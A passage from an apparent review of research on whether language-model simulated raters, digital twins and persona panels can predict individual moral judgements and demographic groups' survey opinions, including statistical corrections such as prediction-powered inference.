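| Decision tree | – | 76.6 | – | 71.1 |
| Neural network | – | 82.4 | – | 76.1 |

The examples changed the eight LLMs' average accuracy from 58.6% to 58.4% when people had to pick, and from 46.5% to 47.8% when they could flip a coin. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly improved in both versions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make better use of examples.

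The neural network, one of the two fitted programs, scored 82.4% using only the same 20 examples, so poor predictions can't be blamed on people's choices being too erratic to predict from that many examples.

When people had to pick, most of what the programs learned was probably common to most respondents. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues fitted one tree and one network to 30 of these choices from each of the 132 people combined, without identifying who had made which choice. On the remaining ten choices per person, the tree scored 77.6% and the network 76.6%. Fitting a separate tree to each person did no better, while fitting separate networks added about six points. When people could also flip a coin, fitting each person separately added seven to ten points, perhaps because people differ in how readily they leave the decision to chance. These comparisons are rough, since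 the two experiments split the choices differently.

The LLMs failed to predict even the part of the judgements that people shared. In the paper's other tests, people generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, tended to prefer patients with fewer dependents. Training on the combined choices raised the accuracy of Qwen-3-14B, a small open model, from 58.0% to 76.7% when people had to pick. That is about as accurate as the combined tree and network, and it required no information about individuals.

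The models also had trouble predicting when a person would flip a coin. The untrained models rarely chose the coin, and replacing it with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. After training, the models did flip, but more than 60% of their flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the person's flips. A panel of such models might roughly match the overall rate of indecision but still be wrong about who hesitates over which patients. Some of these misses may be unavoidable, because someone who is torn may flip the coin on one day and pick a patient on another. Nobody in the study faced the same pair twice, so the data cannot show how often this happens.

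### Inferring values from past comments

A list of choices leaves out people's reasons. In *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, Lee and Goldwasser (2025) used written comments, which often include them. They took the eight people who had commented most on the Reddit forum where posters ask whether they were in the wrong, and collected 18,669 of their verdicts, between 1,782 and 2,857 per person. Their method, SOLAR, works as follows:

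1. An LLM reads each past post and lists the values in conflict, such as a partner's emotional needs and personal freedom. It then infers from the user's comment which value that user put first.
2. The researchers group similar values, which gave 111 general ones.
3. For a new post, the method finds the conflicting values and retrieves the five past comments whose conflicts are most similar. The topics can differ, so a post about a wedding might bring up a comment about money.
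4. GPT-4o reads the five comments and predicts whether the user will call the poster's behaviour acceptable.

Lee and Goldwasser scored the predictions with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The table compares SOLAR with other ways of choosing examples for GPT-4o. A post is contested if less than 70% of the forum agreed on a verdict, which was true of about 45% of the test cases.

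| Examples in the prompt | All eight users | Two most lenient users | Contested posts, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users' comments | 72.2 | 64.5 | 52.7 |
| Random comments by the same user | 75.0 | 73.3 | 55.4 |
| The user's verdicts on similar posts | 72.9 | 67.0 | 56.5 |
| The user's comments on similar posts | 76.8 | 72.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, with both verdicts represented | 77.4 | 74.4 | 57.5 |
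| SOLAR | 78.1 | 73.1 | 60.6 |

GPT-4o scored 72.2 when given other people's comments instead of the user's, so most of SOLAR's score requires no knowledge of the user. SOLAR raised the score by 5.9 points overall and by 8.0 on contested posts. That makes sense, because the majority's verdict is a weaker guide to any one user's when the majority is slim. But SOLAR still scored only 60.6 on contested posts, compared with 60.0 for RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that Lee and Goldwasser trained on each user's past verdicts.

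Across all posts, a user's verdicts on similar cases helped far less on their own than the user's full comments did. The LLMs in the kidney study also had only people's choices, without explanations, which could be one reason the models learned so little from them. This explanation is incomplete, though, because comments were no more useful than verdicts on contested posts.

Two of the eight users called the poster's behaviour unacceptable less than 8% of the time. Always predicting "acceptable" for them would be right in 92% of cases but give a macro F1 of only 48. SOLAR scored 73.1 for these users, slightly less than using random comments by the same user. Almost any sample of their comments shows that they are lenient, but it is hard to predict when they will judge something unacceptable. The test set contained only about 80 such judgements, so differences of about a point between methods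 mean little.

Few people have recorded close to 2,000 moral verdicts that a model could search, and those who have may be unusually consistent or opinionated. A method for predicting most people's judgements therefore has to use other data.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated rater built from detailed data about one real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. Answering took about two and a half hours over four sessions. The questions covered personality (279), cognitive ability (85), economic preferences, common reasoning biases, purchases and 14 demographic facts. The prompt for GPT-4.1 included all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters.

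The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, in which 1,784 of these people and their digital twins answered the same questions. The paper has since appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*. Gupta's (2026) *Science News* report, *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, probably covers the same study.

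Accuracy in the next table is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. Peng and colleagues computed it across people for each outcome, then averaged it over the outcomes.

| Data in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None; answers drawn at random without an LLM | 0.629 | 0.001 |
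| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full data raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a prompt with no personal data, and did not raise it significantly over a prompt with demographic facts alone. The full data improved the correlation more, but only to 0.197, which is still low and in the same range as the 0.28 between the ISSP participants and their personas on family values. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall. The best set-up, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, reached 0.232.

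Peng and colleagues also tested whether a conventional method could learn more from the same data. For each new question, they trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on other participants' answers, with the 500 earlier answers as input. It needed about 180 participants to match the twins, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. In the kidney study, by contrast, simple programs easily beat the LLMs. The examples there were the same kind of choice as the ones being predicted, whereas a personality test contains little information about someone's view of hiring algorithms. A better model could therefore improve these twins only to a limited extent without better data.

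Few of the 164 outcomes are moral judgements. The closest include perceptions of fairness, acceptance of algorithms that select job applicants, willingness to share misinformation, and willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. Others, such as the creativity of ideas and use of Netflix, are clearly not moral. The paper doesn't analyse moral outcomes as a separate domain, so the average correlation of 0.197 is only indirect evidence about moral ratings. Correlations tended to be higher for outcomes about conflict and helping others, and lower for political questions and questions where one answer looks more respectable. A question about whether it is wrong to cheat on one's taxes might belong to both groups.

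### Right on average, wrong about each person

Suppose three people rate an act 2, 4 and 6, and their simulated twins rate it 4, 6 and 2, respectively. Both sets contain the same three numbers, so the twins match the people's mean of 4 and their whole distribution of ratings. But the twins' individual errors are +2, +2 and −4 points, and the correlation between their ratings and the people's is −0.5. Comparing means or distributions can't detect this mismatch because neither depends on which twin gave which rating.

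The same accounting works for any number of people. Write tⱼ for the rating by person j's twin, hⱼ for the person's own rating, d for the difference between the two means, s_t and s_h for the standard deviations of the twins' and people's ratings, and r for the correlation between them. With N people, the mean squared error per person is

(1/N) Σ(tⱼ − hⱼ)² = d² + s_t² + s_h² − 2r × s_t × s_h

A comparison of means measures only d, which is 0 in the example. Both variances are 8/3 and r is −0.5, so the error is 8/3 + 8/3 + 8/3 = 8. Averaging the three squared misses gives the same result, (4 + 4 + 16)/3 = 8.

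The formula also shows why one panel may be unable to both reproduce the spread of opinion and predict individuals well. Predicting the human mean for everyone gives an error of s_h². Twins with the right mean and spread have an error of 2(1 − r)s_h², which is smaller only if r is above 0.5. If r is 0.2, their error would be 1.6s_h², 60% higher than if the human mean were predicted for everyone. The most accurate twins at that correlation would have only a fifth of the human spread, and their error would be 4% below s_h².

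In Peng and colleagues' study, using the full data instead of demographics alone raised the correlation for one outcome, how much people felt a lack of control, from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Twins built from the full data could help a researcher find the people who feel least in control, but their estimates of how strongly any one person feels a lack of control would be only slightly more accurate than those of demographic twins.

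### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which their twins' answers differed from people's. The first is insufficient individuation, which means the twins are too much alike. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed by 17.5% of the scale from the answer the model gave without personal data, and by 25.2% from the real person's answer. This is a serious fault in a panel that should reproduce disagreement, but it may not be one when predicting individuals, because with a correlation near 0.2 the best predictions stay close to the average.

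The second is stereotyping. The twins' answers were only 0.132 of the scale away from those of twins given only demographic facts, so the other data changed them little. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, likewise found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. But the distances alone do not prove stereotyping. Passing moods and careless clicks affect people's answers, so even an ideal twin's answers would differ somewhat from the person's, while two sets of answers from one model share its habits.

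The third distortion, representation bias, is that twins are more accurate for some groups than others. Here they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

The last two distortions are shared errors, which push many twins in the same direction. In the first, which the researchers call ideological bias, twins were more likely than their originals to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more accepting of technology such as hiring algorithms. In the second, hyper-rationality, twins knew facts that their originals did not and failed to show some well-known human biases. They were more likely to show a bias when the experiment was famous, probably because the model's training data included the published result.

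### What interviews add

The project that simulated 1,052 Americans reported much better results. It built its twins from two-hour interviews, and they predicted answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. Peng and colleagues note that the project computed its correlations across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. The difference matters because nearly everyone thinks murder is worse than theft and theft is worse than being late. A twin that gave the population's average rating for each act would correlate strongly with almost any person across acts, even though it contained no information about that person.

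The project's revised paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), answers part of this criticism by applying Peng and colleagues' benchmarks. Simulations built from people's detailed accounts of themselves agreed more with the participants than with the model's default answers, unlike Peng and colleagues' twins. Simulations built from persona descriptions still stereotyped strongly, agreeing with demographic simulations 75% of the time, so the type of data may matter as much as the amount.

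Interviews also improved predictions in HugAgent, a test described in a Chinese news article, Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026). Researchers interviewed 54 people and tested whether models could predict their views on universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing. These are policy opinions, although moral views surely influence them. Adding the interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new hypothetical situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 68.6%, while the participants' own consistency after two weeks was 85.7%. The best accuracy in predicting a person's current beliefs was higher, at 77.6%.

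More interviewing did not reliably improve predictions about new situations. With more interview rounds, one Qwen model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0%. On healthcare, when GPT-4o predicted that someone's view would change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time, but it was right about whether the view would change at all only 49.4% of the time. The trained models in the kidney study had a similar weakness, since they flipped coins but usually not when the person did. An interview can show which considerations matter to someone without showing how strong they must be to change that person's mind.

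## Representing demographic groups

A panel can be wrong about most individuals and still be right about a group, because one simulated Catholic who is too strict can offset another who is too lenient. That would be enough for a researcher who wants to know how Catholics in general would judge an act. But the errors don't offset each other if the model makes the same mistake about every Catholic.

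### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a test of simulated survey respondents in September 2026. It gave a language model the demographic profile and earlier answers of each member of a survey panel, and asked the model to complete new questionnaires as that person. Pew then compared the simulated answers with the real panel's, including by race, age and party.

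*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which covered nearly 300 questions from three recent questionnaires. The simulated share choosing an answer was off by about 12 percentage points on average, which is about the error expected from a random sample of eleven people on an evenly split yes/no question.

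The twins exaggerated differences between groups and, as Smith notes, also made some answers look nearly universal. Both distortions could arise if every twin gave the most common answer in its group. The table illustrates this with the share of each group that agrees with each of two statements.

| | People, group A | People, group B | Twins, group A | Twins, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 60% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
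| Statement 2 | 80% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The human groups differ by 20 points on each statement. The twins differ by 100 points on the first, where the two majorities disagree, and not at all on the second, where the majorities agree. Always giving the group's majority answer therefore exaggerates the first difference and erases the second. Pew's twins were probably less uniform than this because they also had individual answers to draw on, but models in the study of forum dilemmas often returned the same verdict on almost every call.

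If the two groups are the same size, the twins' overall figure for the first statement is correct, at 50%, because the errors cancel: the figure is 40 points too high for group A and 40 points too low for group B. For the second statement, the figures are too high for both groups, and the overall figure is 30 points too high.

Errors about a small group can go unnoticed in a national figure even when other errors don't cancel them out. If a group is a tenth of the population, a 30-point error about it moves that figure by only 3 points. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an early test in which the national results masked many subgroup errors, which averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest groups. Verasight is a survey firm, so it has a commercial interest in the results of such tests.

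### The overall average as a baseline

The simplest prediction for a group is the survey's overall result. This baseline ignores differences between groups, but it is hard to beat because most demographic groups are fairly close to the public as a whole. When Santurkar and colleagues compared 60 American groups with the general public in 2023, every group was closer to the public than any language model they tested was.

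Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested much newer models against this baseline. They measured accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. Let θₖ be the true share choosing option k. The expected squared error of a sample of r people, summed over the options, is V/r, where

V = Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ)

If a model's estimate of a group's answers has an average squared error of G, it is as accurate as a random sample of r = V/G respondents from that group, where V is the variance of one respondent's answer. Both G and V are summed over the answer options. For a question that splits people 60 to 40, V is 0.48. A model that is typically off by 12.6 percentage points on both options has a squared error of 2 × 0.126² = 0.032, so it is as accurate as about 15 respondents. Halving its error to 6.3 points would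 make it as accurate as about 60.

The group test used 246 questions from five weekly American polls that *The Economist* and YouGov ran in October and early November 2026, after the models' training had ended. The polls report results for twenty groups defined by demographics, ideology, party and 2024 vote. Bang and colleagues described a group to each model and asked what percentage of the group would choose each answer. They asked for the percentages directly because a panel of sixteen individual personas had not consistently done better.

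Across the twenty groups, the overall result predicted a group's answers as accurately as 15 respondents from that group would. The eleven GPT and Claude models matched between 6 and 27 respondents, so the best beat this baseline and the weakest did much worse. For men and women, the overall result matched 179 respondents, and the best model only 34. Asking a model specifically about women was therefore much less accurate than assuming that women answer like everyone else.

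### The right direction with a larger error

A group prompt can predict the direction of a difference between groups correctly and still be less accurate than the baseline. Suppose a population has equal numbers of women and men, and 60% of the women and 50% of the men find an act acceptable.

| Prediction | Women | Men | Difference | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall result for both | 55% | 55% | 0 points | 5 points |
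| Panel that exaggerates | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 10 points |
| Panel that is too lenient | 72% | 66% | 6 points | 14 points |

Both panels correctly predict that women are more accepting than men. The first predicts a difference of 30 points instead of the real 10, and its estimate for each group is off by 10 points. The second predicts a difference of 6 points, which is closer, but its estimates for each group are less accurate because it overstates acceptance among both women and men.

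For two equal groups, write g for half the true difference, b for the panel's error on the overall result, and λ for the predicted difference divided by the true one. The panel's errors for the two groups are b + (λ − 1)g and b − (λ − 1)g, so its mean squared error is

b² + (λ − 1)²g²

The baseline's squared error is g², where g measures the difference between men and women. If the panel gets the overall result exactly right, it beats the baseline whenever λ, the factor by which it scales that difference, is between 0 and 2. It can therefore shrink the difference greatly, or nearly double it, and still be useful. But if b, its error on the overall result, is larger than g, the panel does worse than the baseline even when it predicts the difference perfectly. Men and women usually differ little, so g is small and even a modest error on the overall result is enough to make the panel less accurate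 than the baseline.

The baseline has an advantage over the models because it uses a real survey. Without one, a researcher could only imitate the baseline by repeating a model's estimate of the overall result for every group. The best model in the test by Bang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 31 respondents when it estimated the overall results. If its errors there were unrelated to how groups depart from the average, repeating those estimates would be worth 1/(1/31 + 1/15), or about 10 respondents. Its group-specific answers were worth 27, so they contained useful information about the groups.

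### When models shrink differences

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found that models usually make groups look too similar. They used two American surveys, a Pew survey about economic inequality (1,000 people, 63 questions) and a survey about national identity and citizenship (1,513 people, 27 questions). They gave eleven open models eight of a person's answers to other questions, with or without that person's demographic record, which had fifteen fields, including age, education, income and religion.

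The researchers then looked at real differences between groups that were statistically clear and at least 5 points, 1,281 in the Pew survey and 1,268 in the other. They counted a difference as reproduced if the simulated answers also showed a clear difference of at least 5 points in the same direction. For comparison, they fitted a regression to other people's answers to the same question, using the same kinds of information.

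| Result with the person's own record | Median LLM | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Median size relative to the real difference, Pew survey | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Median size relative to the real difference, identity survey | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Differences in circumstances reproduced, Pew survey | 76% | 92% |
| Differences in attitudes reproduced, Pew survey | 22% | 77% |

Circumstances are facts about a person's life, such as savings and debts. Attitudes include views on what causes inequality and what the government owes people, so they are the closest thing here to moral judgements. The models often missed even large differences in attitudes. Among differences of 20 points or more, the median model reproduced 92% of those in circumstances but only 34% of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 99% and 94%, respectively. Wang and colleagues classified the questions after the fact, so they treat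 this comparison as exploratory.

By the formula above, a panel that shrinks differences to 0.21 of their real size but gets the overall result right would still have 38% less squared error than the baseline. But given only the eight answers, these models produced overall distributions that were 22 to 51 points from the real ones, and adding the record improved the median model by less than a point. The survey's overall result would very probably have been a better guide to most groups than these models were.

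### How one model can do both

The results of Wang and colleagues are compatible with Pew's finding that twins exaggerate differences, because simulations that shrink differences on average can still overstate some of them. In the survey about inequality, for example, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The median model put this difference at 51 points when given the income profiles.

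Wang and colleagues suggest that income, age and education predict people's circumstances well, while attitudes vary widely within every group. A model that relies on a group's label can therefore get differences in circumstances roughly right, or overstate them, and still miss differences in attitudes. The effect of politics may also depend on the question. A party label could strongly affect answers about the president, although a persona's politics barely affected judgements of who was to blame in the forum disputes.

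How a study records answers can also affect its results. Wang and colleagues used the probability that a model gave each option, so a twin that was 55% likely to agree counted as 55% agreement. If Pew's twins each had to pick one option, a small shift in probability could have changed many answers at once. That would exaggerate some differences, as in the first row of the twin example, without any change in how the model represents the groups.

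### The label and the person

A panel can reproduce a difference between groups without representing the people in those groups. To show this, Wang and colleagues gave each simulated respondent eight earlier answers from one person and the demographic record of another, chosen at random. They then grouped the simulated answers first by the demographic record in the prompt, and then by the record of the person who had given the eight answers.

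If a prompt combines a low-income person's answers with a high-income record, the model's new answers should resemble those of low-income people if it relies mainly on the person's answers, and those of high-income people if it relies mainly on the record. For the stocks and bonds question, income groups differed by 51 points when the researchers grouped the model's answers by the record in the prompt, but by only 2 points when they grouped them by people's actual incomes.

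The same was true of many other differences. Grouping by the record in the prompt reproduced 36% of real differences in the Pew survey and 25% in the identity survey, while grouping by people's own characteristics reproduced only 12% in both. The regression also followed the label, but it made more use of people's earlier answers. When grouped by people's own characteristics, its predictions reproduced 27% of differences in the Pew survey and 15% in the identity survey.

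This weakens a common way of validating a panel, which is to check that simulated conservatives and liberals, or rich and poor people, differ as the real groups do. A model could pass using little more than the labels, and it would then have no reliable way to predict where a group's views depart from what its label suggests. Swapping the records on questions that people have already answered is a better test.

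### Groups whose views the models misstate

Some of the worst errors involved religion and ethnic origin. For religious groups in the Pew survey, the median model reproduced differences in circumstances at 0.63 of their real size and differences in attitudes at 0.00. In the identity survey, differences between people of different ethnic origins shrank to 0.01 of their real size. The regression recovered 0.45 to 0.67 of these religious and ethnic differences, so the prompts contained enough information to do much better.

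Three examples show what a reader of the simulated results would have got wrong:

- White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that the federal government should not make it a priority to reduce economic inequality. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.
- Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that ensuring retired people have enough to live on is not the federal government's job. Seven models put atheists above Catholics.
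- People of Mexican origin were more likely than people of English origin to see American ancestry as important for being truly American. Six models reversed this.

About one in nine of the clear differences the models showed between groups were in the wrong direction. The share was about a quarter for religion in the Pew survey and almost half for ethnic origin in the identity survey. Larger models reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the Pew differences than smaller ones in the same family, but the best models reproduced only about 60%, compared with 82% for the regression. The comparison included three commercial models, two of which were GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5.

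Pew's finding about Republicans shows that the errors extend beyond minorities and the poor. Instruction tuning is one possible cause. Santurkar and colleagues found that the base models they tested were closest to moderate or conservative people with low incomes, while models trained on human feedback were closest to liberals with high incomes. Those models are more than three years old, so the pattern may not hold for the ones Pew used.

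Data protection rules also treat religion and ethnicity as special categories of data that need a strong justification for use. Wang and colleagues point out that religious and ethnic groups therefore give up some of their most protected information in return for some of the least faithful accounts of their views.

An accurate national mean is not enough to show that a panel represents a demographic group. If a panel predicts that Catholics will object to a medical policy more than atheists will, a researcher would need to know how well it has predicted each group's answers to similar questions, and whether it has got the differences between the groups right. A panel's predictions can be far too high for both groups, as the lenient panel's were for men and women, and still come fairly close to the difference between them. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues) reviewed 211 papers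 on how well language models represent demographic groups and found that only 29% reached positive conclusions.

### When group prompts help

The best evidence for group prompts comes from a second part of Bang and colleagues' experiment. They put the real overall result of each question in the prompt and asked the models only to break it down by group. The table shows how many respondents from the group the predictions were equivalent to.

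| Prediction | Without the overall result | With the overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 163 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 130 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36 |
| Overall result for every group | – | 15 |

On an evenly split yes/no question, the typical sampling error with r respondents is 50/√r points. Claude Fable 5.2's error would therefore fall from about 10 points to 4, compared with 13 for the baseline. All eleven models now beat the baseline, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat it for every kind of group, including men and women.

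Most of the gain comes from removing an error that a model makes about everyone. Suppose a model estimates that 48% of the public and 58% of a group support a policy, but a survey shows that the public figure is 40%. Adding the model's 10-point difference to the surveyed 40% gives an estimate of 50% for the group. If the group's true figure is 52%, the error falls from 6 points to 2.

This correction works when the model's errors for the group and the public are similar. If both have a mean squared error of s² and their correlation is ρ, the mean squared error after the correction is

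2(1 − ρ)s²

The correction helps if ρ is above 0.5. In the weekly polls, ρ was between 0.68 and 0.89, and the correction made the models' predictions worth 1.9 to 4.9 times as many respondents. It raised the value of Claude Fable 5.2's predictions from 27 respondents to 116. Putting the result in the prompt gave 163, so doing this had a benefit beyond the correction's arithmetic.

Most of the information about how groups differ came from the language model rather than the real data. Bang and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on the question wording and on real group results for roughly 200 other questions. Its estimates alone were as informative as answers from 22 respondents per group. Adding Claude Fable 5.2's predictions raised that to 149.

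This is much better than the results for open models in *Necessary for What?* would suggest. If Claude Fable 5.2 had shrunk every difference to a fifth of its real size, its squared error would have been about 64% of the baseline's, even with a perfect overall result. A worth of 163 means that its squared error was only about 9% of the baseline's. The models differ greatly in strength, and the questions are also very different. The weekly polls were mostly about politics around an American election, and several groups were defined by party, ideology or vote, where differences are large and widely reported.

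The finding also held when Bang and colleagues froze their method and applied it to two later weekly reports with 126 questions. Supplying the overall result made the models' group predictions 3.7 to 9.8 times as valuable, and every model again beat the baseline. But both tests relied on one American pollster, and neither shows that a model could predict how a moral judgement, such as whether a kind lie is wrong, varies by religion or ethnic origin.

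Adding personal detail to simulated raters does not replace a real overall result. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, adding voter records and people's other attitudes, among other changes, did not reliably improve predictions, and estimates of President Trump's approval rating got worse. Wang and colleagues found that invented personas with nine details gave larger population and subgroup errors than prompts with no profile. Comparisons between groups did depend on including the detail that defined the groups. When the researchers cut the record from fifteen fields to ten, which removed religion, the median model reproduced 13% of the differences between religious groups, down from 23%.

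## Correcting simulated ratings with a small human sample

Real survey results made simulated group answers far more accurate, but someone had to run the survey first. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) object to simulated raters because of this kind of dependence. If a model gives a surprising verdict on a new moral vignette, people might agree with it, or the model might have reacted to a detail that people would ignore. Harding and colleagues argue that nobody can tell which without further work with human participants. It seems that a researcher could then have simply asked the participants instead of the model.

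Harding and colleagues accept that simulated verdicts are weak evidence of what people think. If GPT-4 calls controlled forest burns morally good, that is some reason to expect that people would too. The stronger reply to their objection is that researchers can use a small human sample to measure a panel's error, as well as to confirm or reject its result. They can then subtract that error from a much larger set of simulated ratings. Whether this is better than using the human ratings alone depends on how well the simulated ratings track differences between people.

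### Prediction-powered inference

The standard method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, relate it to the difference estimator, a much older technique in survey statistics. To estimate the mean rating of one act, a researcher would:

1. Simulate N people whose profiles represent the population, and average their ratings.
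2. Ask n real people from the same population to rate the act, and simulate each of them as well.
3. Subtract each simulated rating from that person's real one, and average the differences.
4. Add this average difference to the average from step 1.

Write yⱼ for person j's rating, fⱼ for the simulated rating of the same person, and gₖ for the ratings from step 1. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ gₖ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

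Suppose 10,000 simulated raters give an act an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. A hundred real people give it an average of 4.9, and their simulated counterparts give it an average of 4.0. The average difference is 0.9, so the corrected estimate is 4.2 + 0.9 = 5.1.

The same estimate can be written as 4.9 + (4.2 − 4.0), the human average plus a small adjustment. The counterparts of the hundred people rated the act 0.2 lower than the whole panel did, which suggests that the sample happens to contain too many low raters. The adjustment adds 0.2 to the human average to compensate.

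A constant bias in the simulated ratings cancels, because it raises or lowers the 4.2 and the 4.0 equally. But if every simulated rater gives the same rating, the adjustment is zero, even if that rating is exactly right. Repeated sampling from one prompt is also useless here, because its random variation is unrelated to differences between people. PPI therefore needs personas or digital twins whose ratings differ roughly as people's do.

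### The gain in precision

Let σ be the standard deviation of people's ratings, s that of the simulated ratings, and r the correlation between people's ratings and those of their simulated counterparts. The variance of the estimate is

s²/N + (σ² + s² − 2rσs)/n

The first term almost disappears when N is very large. The second can exceed σ²/n, the variance of the human average alone. If s = σ and r = 0.28, it is 1.44σ²/n, and 100 people with the panel are worth only 69 without it. Later versions of PPI avoid this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight, λ. With unlimited simulated ratings, the variance becomes

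(σ² + λ²s² − 2λrσs)/n

This is smallest when λ = rσ/s, where it equals

σ²(1 − r²)/n

The corrected estimate from n people is then as precise as an estimate from n/(1 − r²) people without simulated ratings. A sample of 100 people is equivalent to about 109 people at r = 0.28 (100/0.9216) and about 196 at r = 0.7 (100/0.51). In the example above, with equal spreads and r = 0.28, the best weight would shrink the adjustment from 0.2 to 0.056, for an estimate of 4.96.

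The 0.28 is the correlation between the ISSP participants and their personas on family values. It is only illustrative, because it pools 36 questions and so partly reflects differences between questions rather than between people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports similar correlations, of 0.26 to 0.28 on attitude questions, between European Social Survey participants and 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on one participant. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of 0.197 across people. At that correlation, 100 people plus simulated ratings would give about as precise an estimate as 104 people alone.

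Averaging several calls for each persona can raise r by removing chance variation. If chance accounts for half the variance of single simulated ratings, averaging many calls raises a correlation of 0.28 to at most 0.40. At 0.40, 100 human raters combined with the simulated ratings give about the same precision as 119 human raters alone. Any further gain has to come from better predictions of how people differ.

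*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied PPI to moral judgements. It combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones to estimate which factors influence the decisions, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026). The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. By the variance formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, so even with unlimited simulated decisions the data would have been worth only about 11,400 human decisions.

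Other tests found similar gains. Hullman and colleagues cite work on two large social surveys in which adding simulated answers to 100 human ones increased the effective sample size by up to 14%. Wei and Zhu studied 83 outcomes from two American surveys, one of social attitudes and one of health. Conventional programs trained on survey data gave gains of about 7% to 12%, and LLMs gave smaller ones. Gains were generally larger for health outcomes than for opinions.

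These results only partly answer the objection. PPI makes biased simulated ratings usable, but Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the bias reliably would be just as happy with that data alone. A 9% gain in effective sample size reduces the standard error by only 4%. That could matter in an expensive study of thousands of people, but it hardly matters if the alternative is to recruit 109 people instead of 100. Better models may raise the correlation with human ratings, but Hullman and colleagues point out that people's inconsistency limits how predictable they are.

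### How many people a model is worth

With very few human ratings, a different method can help more. Bang and colleagues, who measured a model's accuracy as a number of respondents, treat its estimate as if it came from that many extra people. If n people give an average of x and a model worth w respondents predicts c, the combined estimate is

(nx + wc)/(n + w)

For example, suppose 12 of 20 people find an act acceptable (60%), and a model that is as accurate as a sample of 23 people predicts 45%. The combined estimate is (20 × 60 + 23 × 45)/43, or 52%, and on average it is as accurate as a sample of 43 people. Bang and colleagues tested this on seven survey programmes. For each programme, they used the other six to set the weights for their sixteen models. Combining the models' predictions with 5 real respondents gave estimates as accurate as a sample of 29 people. With 20 respondents the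 equivalent sample was 43, and with 100 it was 123.

This method adds the equivalent of a fixed number of respondents, while PPI's gain is a percentage of the human sample. At a correlation of 0.28, PPI needs a sample of about 270 people to add 23 respondents, so with fewer people, a model equivalent to 23 respondents helps more on average. The average can be a poor guide to a single question, because the worst tenth of questions caused half of the best model's squared error. The human ratings also protect less against such errors than in PPI. In the example, the model's prediction gets slightly more weight than the ratings from the 20 people.

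The researcher also needs to know w, the number of respondents the model is worth, which depends heavily on the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, possibly because its training data included the results, but only 13 to 79 on the other six programmes. Guessing too low is safer, because any weight up to 2w still improves on the human average, while larger weights can give a worse estimate.

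*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) uses confidence intervals to define a model's worth. If 40% of people would say yes and the model's average is 60%, a large enough simulated panel gives a narrow interval near 60% that excludes the true value. The paper therefore uses questions with known human answers to find how many simulated answers an interval can include before it misses the human average too often. By this method, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on OpinionQA survey questions. On school mathematics questions, where the task was to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, all eight models were worth about 20 people or fewer.

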